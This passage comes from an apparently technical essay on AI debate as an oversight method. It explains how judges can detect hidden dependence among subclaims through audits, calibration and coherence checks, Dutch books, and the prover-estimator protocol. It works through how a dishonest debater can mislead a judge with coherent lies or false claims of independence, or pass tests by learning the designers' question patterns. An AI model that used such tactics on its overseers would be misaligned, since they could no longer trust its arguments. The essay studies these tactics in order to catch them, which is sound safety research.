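A shared cause is much easier to detect. The judge opens one leaf per debate and opens a second only if the first is false, which happens once every 100 debates on average. If all the readings come from one instrument, the second leaf is certainly false too. If the leaves were independent, it would be false only 1% of the time, so one false second leaf is 100-to-1 evidence against independence. The same procedure works badly on Alice's argument, where the second leaf is always true. Independent leaves would give that result 99% of the time, so the judge needs 299 second looks, or about 30,000 debates, to reject independence at the 5% level.

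### Dependence that pair audits cannot find

No audit of pairs can detect the correlation among the three subclaims in the example of the lamp with two switches. Any two of them behave exactly as independent subclaims would, so the proof for single leaves also works for pairs.

We can extend the pattern to any number n of subclaims by wiring a lamp to n − 1 switches so that it is on when an odd number of them are up. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the others. The subclaims are that the lamp is on and, for each switch, that it is up. Any n − 1 of these subclaims are independent, so a judge who leaves even one unchecked in each debate learns nothing about the dependence. A judge who checks them all will find that the number of true subclaims is always even. If all n were independent, the number would be even only half the time, and the chance of an even number in five debates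 in a row would be about 3%.

This extreme pattern matters little in long arguments. With ten subclaims, all ten are true 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% under independence, and no judge would accept the conclusion in either case.

In the dangerous mixture, 100 subclaims each have a 99% chance of being true and every pair is independent, yet exactly one subclaim is false in 99% of debates. A judge who checked only pairs would keep believing that the whole argument holds 37% of the time, no matter how many pairs they checked. Checking every subclaim in four debates would reveal the problem 96% of the time.

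### What pair data can guarantee

Suppose the judge has somehow learned the exact probability that each pair of subclaims fails together. An inequality that Hunter published in 1976, and Worsley in 1982, turns this into a guarantee for the whole argument. Draw links between subclaims until all are connected, without making a loop. A hundred subclaims then have 99 links. If qᵢ is the chance that subclaim i is false and qᵢⱼ the chance that i and j are both false, then

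P(at least one false) ≤ (sum of qᵢ over all subclaims) − (sum of qᵢⱼ over the links).

To see why, suppose a debate has k ≥ 1 false subclaims. At most k − 1 links can join two false subclaims, because k links among k subclaims would make a loop. So whenever the argument fails, the number of false subclaims minus the number of such links is at least 1. Averaging over debates gives the inequality. The judge may use any set of links without loops, and the best set is the one whose pairs fail together most often.

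For 100 subclaims at 99% with every pair independent, Hunter's inequality limits the chance that at least one is false to 1 − 99 × 0.0001, or 99.01%. The argument therefore holds at least 0.99% of the time, which is the minimum that Ramachandra and Natarajan derived. When pairs are not independent, the inequality can be slightly loose. In one of their four-event examples, it gives an upper limit of 80% on the chance that at least one event happens, while the true maximum is 78.4%.

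Pair data also lower the most favourable value. *The Maximal Probability that k-wise Independent Bits are All 1* (2008) studies how likely it can be that all n statements are true when every group of k is independent. Berend (2024), in *Exact expressions for the maximal probability*, calls computing this maximum in every case a long-standing question. For the 100 subclaims, the limits are easy to work out:

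| What the judge knows, besides the 99% marginals | Lowest chance that all hold | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 99% |
| Every pair is independent | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| Every group of three is independent | 33.3% | 49.0% |
| All 100 are independent | 36.6% | 36.6% |

Perfect knowledge of all 4,950 pairs therefore rules out the claim that the subclaims stand or fall together, but barely raises the guarantee.

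Hunter's inequality is much more useful to an honest debater whose subclaims share a cause. If the subclaims always fail together, each link subtracts 1%, and the upper bound on the chance that any subclaim fails drops to 1 − 99 × 0.01, or 1%. The argument then has at least a 99% chance of holding, as the debater said.

This can work with a realistic number of audits. If the judge arranges the subclaims in a chain, the chance that the argument fails is at most the chance that the first subclaim is false plus, for each link, the chance that the later subclaim is false while the earlier one is true. To guarantee that the argument holds at least 90% of the time, the chance per link must average no more than about 0.09%. The judge could establish this with 95% confidence by auditing about 3,300 random links and finding no such case. A judge who assumes nothing about dependence needs about as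 many audits, but also needs every subclaim to be 99.9% likely, instead of the 99% that is enough here.

### Testing for dependence of any kind

Four debates were enough to expose Alice because the judge knew what to look for. A judge with no particular suspicion has a harder task and needs a general test for independence. Each sample for this test is a debate with every leaf opened. The test should accept if the subclaims are independent and reject if their joint distribution is at least ε away from every independent distribution. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

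In 2001, Batu and colleagues published an algorithm for testing independence. *Optimal Testing for Properties of Distributions* (2015) gives a test that needs on the order of the square root of the number of joint outcomes, divided by ε², in samples. For 100 yes-or-no subclaims, the square root alone is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and each sample is a debate. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) proves matching lower bounds, so no test can do better in the worst case. Even two yes-or-no subclaims need on the order of 1/ε² samples.

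In the worst case, subclaims have probabilities near 50%, so outcomes are spread over all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. If the subclaims are independent and each has a 99% probability, all but about 0.3% of debates have at most four false subclaims. There are about four million such combinations, so the same square-root rule gives a rough estimate of a few thousand debates needed, before dividing by ε².

The judge could instead test only whether small groups of subclaims are independent. *On closeness to k-wise uniformity* (O'Donnell and Zhao, 2018) covers the case where each subclaim is true half the time. Its test checks every group of up to k among n subclaims using on the order of nᵏ/δ² samples, where δ is the distance from independence it must detect. A 2007 test by Alon and colleagues needed (log n)ᵏ⁺¹ times as many. O'Donnell and Zhao also prove that checking pairs takes at least on the order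 of n/δ² samples. Ignoring constants and δ, checking 100 subclaims therefore takes between 100 and 10,000 debates for pairs, and up to a million for groups of three. Subclaims that pass can still be dependent in larger groups.

*Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples* (2017) considers a tester who can fix some of the outcomes and sample the rest conditional on them. The number of samples then grows only as n⁶/ε⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 subclaims, that is still 10¹² before dividing by ε⁵. A judge also usually can't ask for a debate in which the first fifty leaves are true. The designer of a factoring test can arrange this by multiplying two primes and choosing the smaller one from a particular part of the range. The designer also knows which leaf is false, so opening the whole debate takes no extra work.

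Bob can use the gap between four debates and 10¹⁵ even when he can't locate the flaw. If he says that exactly one subclaim is false every time, the judge can only compare his account with Alice's.

### Calibration over joint outcomes

The judge might instead test whether a debater's joint forecasts are calibrated, without relying on a rival account. In the strictest version, the judge collects the debates in which the debater gave the same complete joint forecast and compares each outcome's frequency with its stated probability.

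Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, prove that with k possible outcomes, telling a perfectly calibrated forecaster from one who is at least α away from calibration takes at least (c/α)^((k−1)/2) samples, where c is a constant. Ten subclaims have 1,024 joint outcomes, so even if c/α were only 2, the judge would need about 10¹⁵⁴ debates. The number is so large because a debater can give a different joint forecast each time, so the judge rarely sees the same one twice. A debater who always gave the same joint forecast would be far easier to test.

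Checking each outcome separately is easy, but it is a weak test. Gopalan and colleagues give the example of a program that labels pictures. Its probabilities for "cat" and for "dog" may each be calibrated, while their sum is a poorly calibrated probability that the picture shows either animal.

Suppose the program divides pictures into four equally common groups:

| Stated cat, dog | Actual cat, dog | Stated "cat or dog" | Actual "cat or dog" |
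|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20% | 10%, 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 20%, 40% | 30%, 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 40%, 20% | 50%, 30% | 60% | 80% |
| 40%, 40% | 30%, 30% | 80% | 60% |

Of the pictures given a 20% chance of showing a cat, 20% do, and of those given a 40% chance, 40% do. The same is true for dogs. But none of the stated sums is right.

Gopalan and colleagues address this by requiring approximate calibration for every set of outcomes, such as "cat or dog". For a fixed error α, the number of samples needed then grows as a power of k, the number of possible outcomes, instead of exponentially in k. This is a large improvement for a thousand labels, but in a debate k doubles with every added subclaim.

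A judge rarely needs to check every combination of subclaims. If the conclusion requires every subclaim to be true, the only joint outcome that matters is that they are all true. The number of debates needed to check calibration on that outcome doesn't grow with the number of subclaims.

### Scoring the conclusion

The test that takes the least work uses questions whose correct answers are already known. The debater's answers imply a probability that the argument holds, and the judge compares this probability with the truth without examining any of the leaf subclaims.

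Alice says her 100 subclaims are independent, which implies that her argument has a 37% chance of holding. The judge tests this by giving her numbers already known to be composite. If the subclaims were independent, seven such arguments would all fail only 4% of the time, so seven questions are enough to reject her claim of independence at the 5% level. If she instead says that the subclaims share a cause, which implies a 99% chance that her argument holds, one question is enough.

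Redundant evidence takes longer to detect from outcomes. The five water laboratories that share a supplier give a wrong majority once in 100 cases, while Alice's claim that they are independent implies a rate of once in 100,000. The judge will wait about 100 questions for the first wrong majority, but that error is 1,000 times as likely with a shared supplier as with independent laboratories.

A known answer shows whether the conclusion is true, but not always whether the argument holds. If the subclaims imply the conclusion and the conclusion is false, at least one subclaim must be false. If the conclusion is true, the argument may still contain a false step, and a debater who doubted it may have been right. False conclusions are therefore a clearer test, but if a designer used only those, a debater could learn to assign every argument a probability of zero without understanding how the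 subclaims depend on each other. In the factoring example, the designer can avoid this by mixing in real primes, for which all 100 subclaims are true.

### Questions without known answers

Designers want to use debate on questions that nobody can yet answer. Barnes and Christiano expected that without known answers, almost any reward system would favour what sounds plausible to a supervisor over what the model believes. Scoring debaters on known conclusions helps with this only if they are as honest and skilled on other questions.

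Much of the evidence on debate comes from subjects with checkable answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used competition mathematics so that the researchers could measure accuracy. Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training with an AI judge alone and training on the correct answers. The researchers left tasks without clear answers to later work, and suggested using a more powerful model's verdict in place of a known answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, used code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate improved on consultancy, in which a single model argues without an opponent, only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

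In studies of confidence in single answers, calibration transfers unevenly from one set of questions to another. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections learned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved calibration on a harder set, but corrections learned on the harder set generally worsened calibration on GSM8K. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning, and calibration also improved on science and trivia questions. *CALIBER* still describes calibration on unfamiliar material as challenging.

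Other results are worse. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used easy questions to set a confidence threshold meant to keep the risk of error below a target. On questions that were hard for a separate model, the risk for one model, Qwen, was 23.3%, well above the target. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that on much harder biomedical questions, confidence was almost useless even for ranking right answers above wrong ones, a problem that adjusting the stated numbers cannot fix.

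People similarly tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) favours the simple explanation that confidence follows accuracy only loosely and so varies less than accuracy does. If debaters show the same effect, a good record on questions easy enough to have known answers will make them look more trustworthy than they are on the other questions.

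Calibration may transfer less well between subjects for joint probabilities than for separate ones, because the dependence between subclaims varies so much by subject. For example, learning why Alice's factoring arguments always contain one flaw won't help her or the judge determine whether five laboratories buy from one supplier.

*The Neural Testbed* found that some popular machine-learning methods predicted single outcomes accurately but did badly on joint predictions, and that the quality of joint predictions determined how well the methods did on decision tasks. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) reduced the computation needed for joint scoring by choosing two inputs at random and scoring predictions of many outcomes at those two. After tuning, the methods it tested were about equally good at single predictions but differed significantly on joint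 ones. Their results on artificial problems were also a good guide to their results on real data. This is some encouraging evidence about general skill, but the methods had no one to persuade, and a debater may have a reason to behave differently when nobody can check the answer.

The choice of test questions can also mislead the judge. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, examined questions that other researchers had generated from news reports. Even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of one set correctly by using shortcuts in the questions. A debater could likewise pass a test on known conclusions by learning which kinds of question the test's designers tend to include.

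Paleka and colleagues also show how a hidden cause can link the test questions. If each side has an even chance of winning the presidency, someone in 2023 forecasting the American politics of 2025 can pick a winner and base every answer on that guess. Suppose 100 questions all depend on the election. An honest forecaster who says 50% each time gets a Brier score of 0.25 per question. One who guesses gets 0 on every question if the guess is right and 1 on every question if it is wrong. That average of 0.5 is worse, but the guesser still beats the honest forecaster half the time. If a designer tests many debaters on questions that all depend on one unsettled theory and keeps the best scorer, that debater will probably be one who guessed.

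*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* proposes to keep a system honest after training by continuing to train it on questions that arise in use. This narrows the gap between the test and the real task, and the proposal covers only settings where a few mistakes can do little harm. But the judge provides the reward on those new questions, because no answer is available to score the conclusion against.

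When no one knows the answer to the main question, the judge can still open a few randomly chosen debates in full and check whether all the subclaims hold. This tests joint claims on the questions for which the judge has to rely on them. It works only if the argument is short enough to open in full and someone can settle every leaf.

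## Checking joint claims against each other

A judge who can't audit anything can still compare a debater's answers with one another. The probability that A and B are both true doesn't depend on which of them comes first, so

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B).

The judge asks one copy of the debater for the two numbers on the left and another copy for the two on the right. If the products differ, at least one of the four answers is wrong, and the judge can tell this without knowing whether A or B is true. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) applies the same test to models that make predictions from tables of data.

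The copies must not see each other's answers, and Barnes and Christiano had already proposed a suitable rule, called cross-examination. They wanted to stop debaters from making an ambiguous statement and choosing its meaning later. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine. If the copy's answers contradict the debater's, the opponent can show the judge both. Bob could use the same copies to ask for probabilities in different orders.

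Suppose Alice relies on two water tests, each with an 80% chance of being right. Let A be the claim that the first test is right and B the claim that the second is. One part of her argument needs both tests to be right, so she wants A and B to look connected. Another part needs only one to be right, so she wants them to look independent. A copy of Alice defending the first part says that B is 95% likely given A, which makes the chance of both 76%. A copy defending the second part says that A is 80% likely given B, which makes the chance of both 64%. The Boole–Fréchet bounds allow anything from 60% to 80%, so neither figure looks wrong by itself.

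### Bets that lose in every outcome

Bob can profit from this contradiction if Alice has to accept bets at her stated probabilities. At 80%, a ticket that pays $100 if A is true costs $80. A ticket on B given A works the same way, except that the seller refunds the price if A is false. Bob sells tickets to the first copy and buys tickets from the second. The table shows his gain or loss in dollars.

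| Bob's bet | Both true | Only A true | Only B true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a $95 ticket on A at 80% | −19 | −19 | +76 | +76 |
| Sells a $100 ticket on B given A at 95% | −5 | +95 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys an $80 ticket on B at 80% | +16 | −64 | +16 | −64 |
| Buys a $100 ticket on A given B at 80% | +20 | 0 | −80 | 0 |
| Total | +12 | +12 | +12 | +12 |

Alice loses $12 whatever happens, which is the gap between 76% and 64% on a $100 ticket. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) sets out Bruno de Finetti's theorem, published in the 1930s, that a Dutch book exists against a set of probabilities exactly when no joint distribution fits them.

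Incoherence also worsens Alice's score under a proper scoring rule. If the judge applies the Brier score to both of her figures for the joint claim, her total penalty is 0.1872 if A and B are both true and 0.9872 otherwise. If both copies had said 70%, the penalties would have been 0.18 and 0.98, both lower. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that, under any continuous proper scoring rule, for every incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome.

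A debater trained on scores for joint claims therefore has a reason to be coherent even if nobody compares her answers. But Predd and colleagues also prove that no rival forecast scores better than a coherent one in every outcome, so if Alice's lie is coherent, the judge needs actual outcomes to penalize it.

### When logic links the subclaims

Coherence checks are strongest when the judge knows that some combinations of subclaims are impossible. In Barnes and Christiano's formal-logic argument for a false claim F, exactly one of the four leaves is false each time, and each leaf is true 75% of the time. If Alice calls the leaves independent, she implies a 32% chance that all four are true, when the actual chance is zero.

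The logical form of the leaves is enough to show that Alice's probabilities are inconsistent. At most one leaf can be false, whether or not F is true, so there are five possible outcomes, one for each leaf being false and one for all four being true. Alice gives 25% to each of the first four outcomes and 32% to the last, a total of 132%. If Bob sells her a $100 ticket on each outcome at those prices, she pays him $132 and he pays out $100 on the one that occurs. He gains $32 without knowing which leaf is false, if any, or whether F is true.

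The judge can also use this to show that Alice is miscalibrated without opening a leaf. If her five probabilities were calibrated, they would match five frequencies that add up to 100%. Hers add up to 132%, so her errors must total at least 32 percentage points. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) works out how much miscalibration an observer can prove this way. Kato ran a preregistered study of four prediction systems on two data sets. Seven of the eight combinations passed a pilot stage, and Kato proved some miscalibration in all seven, with lower bounds on the average error from 0.029 to 0.194.

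The factoring argument is harder to attack. Bob knows that only one part of the range contains a factor. If the judge accepted that two parts can't both contain one, Bob could sell Alice a ticket on each possible flaw and another on there being no flaw, and collect $137 for every $100 he paid out. But Alice can deny that claim, because many composite numbers have several small factors. Subclaims in ordinary language raise the same difficulty, since their wording may not show which ones exclude each other.

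### The cost of a complete check

A complete check determines whether any joint distribution fits everything a debater has said. George Boole posed this problem in 1854, and computer scientists call it probabilistic satisfiability. Finger reports that Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou showed in 1988 that it is NP-complete, even for some kinds of statement whose ordinary logical consistency is easy to check. The problem remains NP-complete with conditional probabilities, unless a single constraint combines probabilities that have different conditions. It then becomes PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder.

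A coherent debater can spare the judge the search for a joint distribution. If k probability statements are coherent, some joint distribution fits them while giving positive probability to at most k + 1 combinations of true and false subclaims. The debater lists those combinations with their probabilities, and the judge checks each statement by adding up the relevant ones.

Suppose Alice gives each of her 100 factoring subclaims a 99% chance of being true and gives all of them together 36.6%. She can show that these 101 probabilities are consistent by assigning probabilities to 102 combinations: all true (36.6%), all false (0.37%), and exactly one false (0.63% for each of the 100 subclaims). Each subclaim then has a 0.63% + 0.37% = 1% chance of being false, which matches her 99%. The judge can confirm this consistency with a pocket calculator, but the 36.6% is still wrong.

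Proving that a large set of statements is incoherent is harder for Bob. He has to produce a Dutch book, and the judge has to confirm that it wins under every possible combination of truth values, of which there may be 2¹⁰⁰.

Checking a few statements at a time takes little computation but can miss a contradiction. In one of Finger's examples, a doctor believes that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, and studies find each gene in 60% of patients. Checking any two of the genes reveals no contradiction, because every patient could have at least one of them and 20% could have both. But patients have only 1.8 of the three genes on average, so they can't all have at least two.

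### How coherent language models are

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models on ten identities and inequalities, using questions about future events. They asked about each statement separately and counted a failure when the contradiction was at least as bad as giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, then a leading reasoning model, failed often:

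| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| The same for three statements | 30% | 54% |
| P(A and B) is within the Boole–Fréchet bounds | 24% | 23% |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |

Models that did better on the first check also tended to forecast better. The correlation between violations of that check and the Brier score was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Some of this link may exist because more capable models are better at both tasks.

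Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation check and two others. That forecaster would fail the first check in the table, since 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks. This made the forecasts more consistent on those checks, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

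The best models of 2026 are much more coherent. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of a claim. In separate conversations, he asked for the probability of each possible hidden state and the probability of the claim given that state, from which the claim's probability can be calculated. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9.

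The gaps were largest when a claim combined several subclaims and the evidence was described only in words. In those cases, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was equivalent to about 19 points for a probability near 50%, compared with about 4 for Sol and 6 for Opus. Potash asked some questions in three wordings, which let him separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's mostly came from instability, while Gemini's persisted across wordings. A judge who asks only once could mistake instability for a lasting contradiction.

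In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors against the true probability, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Coherence checks can therefore help find honest mistakes as well as lies.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns, putting each question in a separate session. They calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee against each model. This profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Adding questions about two stocks jointly raised the guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B by about 0.24 cents.

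They also found that GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when it saw all 14 questions about a stock at once, so a judge who wants to catch contradictions has to put the questions to separate copies. Irrelevant remarks could increase incoherence tenfold. One of the most damaging was a note from the user whose "gut says the probability is around 70%". If Bob can word the questions, he may therefore be able to make an honest debater contradict herself by adding such remarks.

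The method used to get probabilities from the judge also affects how consistent they are. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B about claims and their negations, whose probabilities should add up to 100%. The totals were off by 29 points on average when the researchers used the model's internal probabilities for answering "yes" or "no", but by only 12 points when the model wrote its probabilities out. Totals from Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, were off by 6 points, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would explain.

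In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested models that were defending a side rather than answering questions. They ran 60 policy debates among ten models and had each debater privately state its chance of winning after every speech. Debaters gave their first estimate after writing their own opening speech but before seeing their opponent's. Only one side can win, so these estimates should have averaged 50%, but they averaged 72.9%. By the closing speeches the average was 83.3%, and in 61.7% of debates both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance.

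The averages show that the debaters were overconfident, but Prasad and Nguyen go too far when they call that last result logically impossible, because two debaters can disagree without either being incoherent. Average confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When these models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

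Arguing for a side may therefore shift a model's probabilities. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a theoretical paper by Andrews, recommends testing coherence within one fixed role, because it isn't clear that a model's answers should agree across roles. In a debate, this means comparing copies of Alice that all defend the same answer.

### A coherent lie

Alice can pass the order-swapping test by claiming that her factoring subclaims are independent. Every copy gives 99% for every subclaim, regardless of the order or what the judge asks it to assume. The products then agree in every order, and they imply about a 37% chance that all 100 subclaims are true. These answers define a joint distribution, so they are coherent and Bob can't build a Dutch book against them, unless the judge knows of a logical link that rules out some combination.

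Kato states that any predictor whose answers are always coherent passes every coherence check, even if those answers are unrelated to the truth. Passing therefore means only "not refuted". Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent but certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%.

Separate copies can also easily keep up the lie that the subclaims are independent, because each copy can ignore the condition and repeat the marginal probability. Telling the truth consistently is harder for Bob. His copies must lower their probabilities by the right amount at each step, reaching zero for the last subclaim, whatever order the judge asks in. Any mistake makes him look incoherent, and the experiments suggest that models make mistakes more often when questions link several events.

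A judge who rewarded coherence alone could therefore favour Alice over Bob. *Revealed Rationality* proposes using the size of the best Dutch book as a penalty in training. Training debaters this way would also require scoring them against real outcomes, because the penalty alone might teach them to call all subclaims independent.

Comparing pairs of subclaims wouldn't expose Alice even if her copies were careless. Any two of her subclaims are so weakly correlated that differences of one or two points between copies, which are normal even for the best models, would hide the correlation completely.

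Coherence checks stop Alice from changing how dependent she says the subclaims are to suit each part of her argument. For the two water tests, she has to choose one figure for the chance that both are right. If she says 76%, she can claim only an 84% chance that at least one is right, instead of the 96% she could claim if she treated the tests as independent.

They also make it harder to mislead by saying only true things. In the two-switch lamp example, if the judge asks for the chance that all three subclaims are true, Alice has to answer zero or say something false. Once she has committed to 37% for her factoring arguments, the judge can test that figure on numbers already known to be composite, and Bob can respond with his own figure of zero.

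## Prover-estimator debate and joint estimates

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims but never states a probability. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are, separately and in combination, so Alice can't call her own subclaims independent. To earn more than a small starting reward, she has to point out errors in Bob's probabilities.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published this protocol in 2025. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving, Piliouras, Chen, Li and Xun published a corrected version, which works as follows:

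1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. She splits the claim into q subclaims. A rule agreed in advance settles the claim once the subclaims are settled. For example, the rule may require all of them to be true, or most of them.
4. Bob gives a joint distribution over the 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims.
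5. A trusted random draw picks one combination from Bob's distribution. The outcome is 1 if the rule makes the claim true in that combination, and 0 otherwise.
6. If Alice said "too low", she receives the outcome minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the earlier probability minus the outcome. If she said "about right", she receives nothing. Bob loses whatever she gains.
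7. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate starts again from step 2 with that subclaim as the claim and Bob's marginal probability for it.

Alice receives the starting reward if her answer matches one drawn at random using Bob's first probability. The rewards grow from round to round, so a gain in a late round outweighs all earlier losses. In the last round, the judge checks the claim directly, and the judge's verdict replaces the random draw.

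The random draw shows only what Bob's joint distribution implies about the claim, not which subclaims are true. Step 6 therefore checks whether two of Bob's own statements are coherent with each other, and attaches a reward to the result. Under Barnes and Christiano's 2020 rule, debaters gave conditional answers along one path, whereas Bob's joint distribution covers every path.

### Ten subclaims and one flaw

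Suppose Alice makes her factoring argument with ten equally likely parts, so each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. Bob assigns a probability of 0% to her claim that the number is prime, and Alice says this is too low.

If Bob gives each subclaim 90% and treats them as independent, all ten are true in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the draws from his distribution. He has just put that probability at 0%, so Alice gains 0.35 on average without knowing anything about where the factor is. Bob could remove the inconsistency by giving her claim 35% at the start, but Alice would then receive the starting reward for a false answer 35% of the time.

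If Bob instead says that exactly one subclaim is false and equally likely to be any of the ten, no draw makes all ten true. His joint estimate for Alice's claim is then 0%, which matches his earlier estimate, so she gains nothing. She then picks a subclaim, which Bob puts at 90%, and the judge checks it. If she has said "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero.

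The table compares these estimates with two others. It gives Alice's average gain when she predicts the better direction, before the scaling that makes later rounds worth more.

| Bob's estimate | His chance that all ten are true | Alice's gain from inconsistency | Alice's gain at the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is false | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Independent, 90% each | 35% | 0.35 | 0 |
| Independent, 50% each | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.40 |
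| All certainly true | 100% | 1 | 0.10 |

Bob could bring his joint estimate close to 0% by lowering each subclaim's probability to 50%, but Alice would then gain at the leaf. Only one joint distribution gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and all ten together a 0% chance. With ten subclaims at 90%, an average of one is false, and since at least one is always false, exactly one must be false every time.

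The judge checks a single leaf in this debate. Audits of one leaf per debate can't by themselves reveal dependence between subclaims, but Bob has also committed to a probability for the whole claim, and his joint estimate has to agree with it. This check detects only dependence that changes the claim's probability. If the rule is a majority vote, Bob can misdescribe how the subclaims are connected as long as he leaves the probability that the majority is right unchanged.

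### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one result about an honest Alice and one about a dishonest Alice. The first, called completeness, applies when Alice can answer every subclaim she raises and her splits are stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims can change the probability of the claim only a little. She then has a strategy that guarantees her a minimum average reward against any Bob, however much computing power he has.

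Alice answers truthfully and always picks the subclaim on which Bob is furthest from the truth. If Bob has misstated the original question, he must either return to the truth in some round, which makes him inconsistent, or face the judge's verdict at the leaf. Alice knows the truth, so she can predict the direction of his error and profit from it. Because the payments grow, she gains more from this than she lost earlier.

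Soundness means that for every strategy a dishonest Alice might use, some Bob can limit her average reward to roughly the honest minimum multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly. In the 2025 version, the minimum is just under 1/n for a question n bits long, so an Alice who is right on 80% of questions can get at most slightly more than 0.8/n. These rewards are small, but a designer needs only about n debates to see a useful training signal. Ordinary recursive debate could require a much higher power of n if Bob picked subclaims at random.

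Soundness doesn't require stability, so Bob can limit Alice's reward even when she uses a fragile or obfuscated argument. If a true answer has no stable argument, the protocol may fail to reward that answer, but it still doesn't reward lying.

To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a Bob for a given Alice. He starts by giving every combination of subclaims the same probability. If some test would let Alice tell his probabilities from the truth, he shifts them in the direction the test indicates, and he repeats this until no such test remains. In the factoring example, "exactly one is false, and it could be any of them" is an estimate Alice can't tell from the truth. The limit on the number of shifts doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are.

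Nobody can run this construction in practice, because each shift requires knowing the correct answers. It proves that a small enough Bob exists, but training still has to produce one.

The estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, q, because he has to represent a probability for each of the 2^q combinations. It grows as q·2^(3q) in the 2026 version of the paper and as q·2^(2q) in the 2025 version. Ignoring other factors, the 2026 formula gives about 160,000 for five subclaims, 11 billion for ten and 10⁹² for a hundred. Alice, the prover, therefore has to make many small splits instead of one large one.

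Small splits suit the factoring argument. If Alice cuts the range in half, Bob says exactly one half contains a factor, which gives each of her subclaims 50%. If she then cuts one of those halves in two, he says both quarters are clear 50% of the time and each one alone contains a factor 25% of the time. This agrees with his earlier 50% and gives each new subclaim 75%. He never needs more than four probabilities in a round, and together they describe a single flaw that could be anywhere in the range.

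Soundness also assumes that Bob knows whatever Alice knows. Suppose Alice has found the factor, while Bob still thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the ten parts. She can pick the false subclaim, which he puts at 90%, say "too high" and gain 0.9. A reader raised this problem when commenting on a forum post about the 2025 version, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same or similar abilities. Bob could also see Alice's reasoning or the information she was given. Irving wrote that the guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger model.

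Another reader asked what happens if judges have a systematic bias, such as rating pleasant-sounding claims as probable. Alice chooses the wording of the subclaims, so she could lead the judge to give contradictory verdicts on the leaf claims. Bob would then have to disagree with the judge or contradict himself, and Alice could benefit either way. Irving agreed that this was a serious problem and said that a different protocol might tolerate some kinds of systematic error.

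### The error in the 2025 version

The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on what counts as a small error, and the 2025 version defined this wrongly. In its main theorem, a split was stable if the claim's probability was within ε/2 of the truth whenever all of Bob's conditional probabilities were within ε of the truth. These are his probabilities for each subclaim given each possible set of answers to the subclaims before it.

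The 2026 version instead requires that if each marginal probability is within ε of the truth, the claim's probability is wrong by at most ρ times ε. This must hold for every joint distribution with those marginals, and so for every form of dependence that Bob might state.

The difference matters when Bob's errors all occur together. The following example is a reconstruction from the two definitions and isn't in either version of the paper. Suppose all five water laboratories gave correct readings, and an honest Alice argues that the majority is right. Let ε be 10 percentage points.

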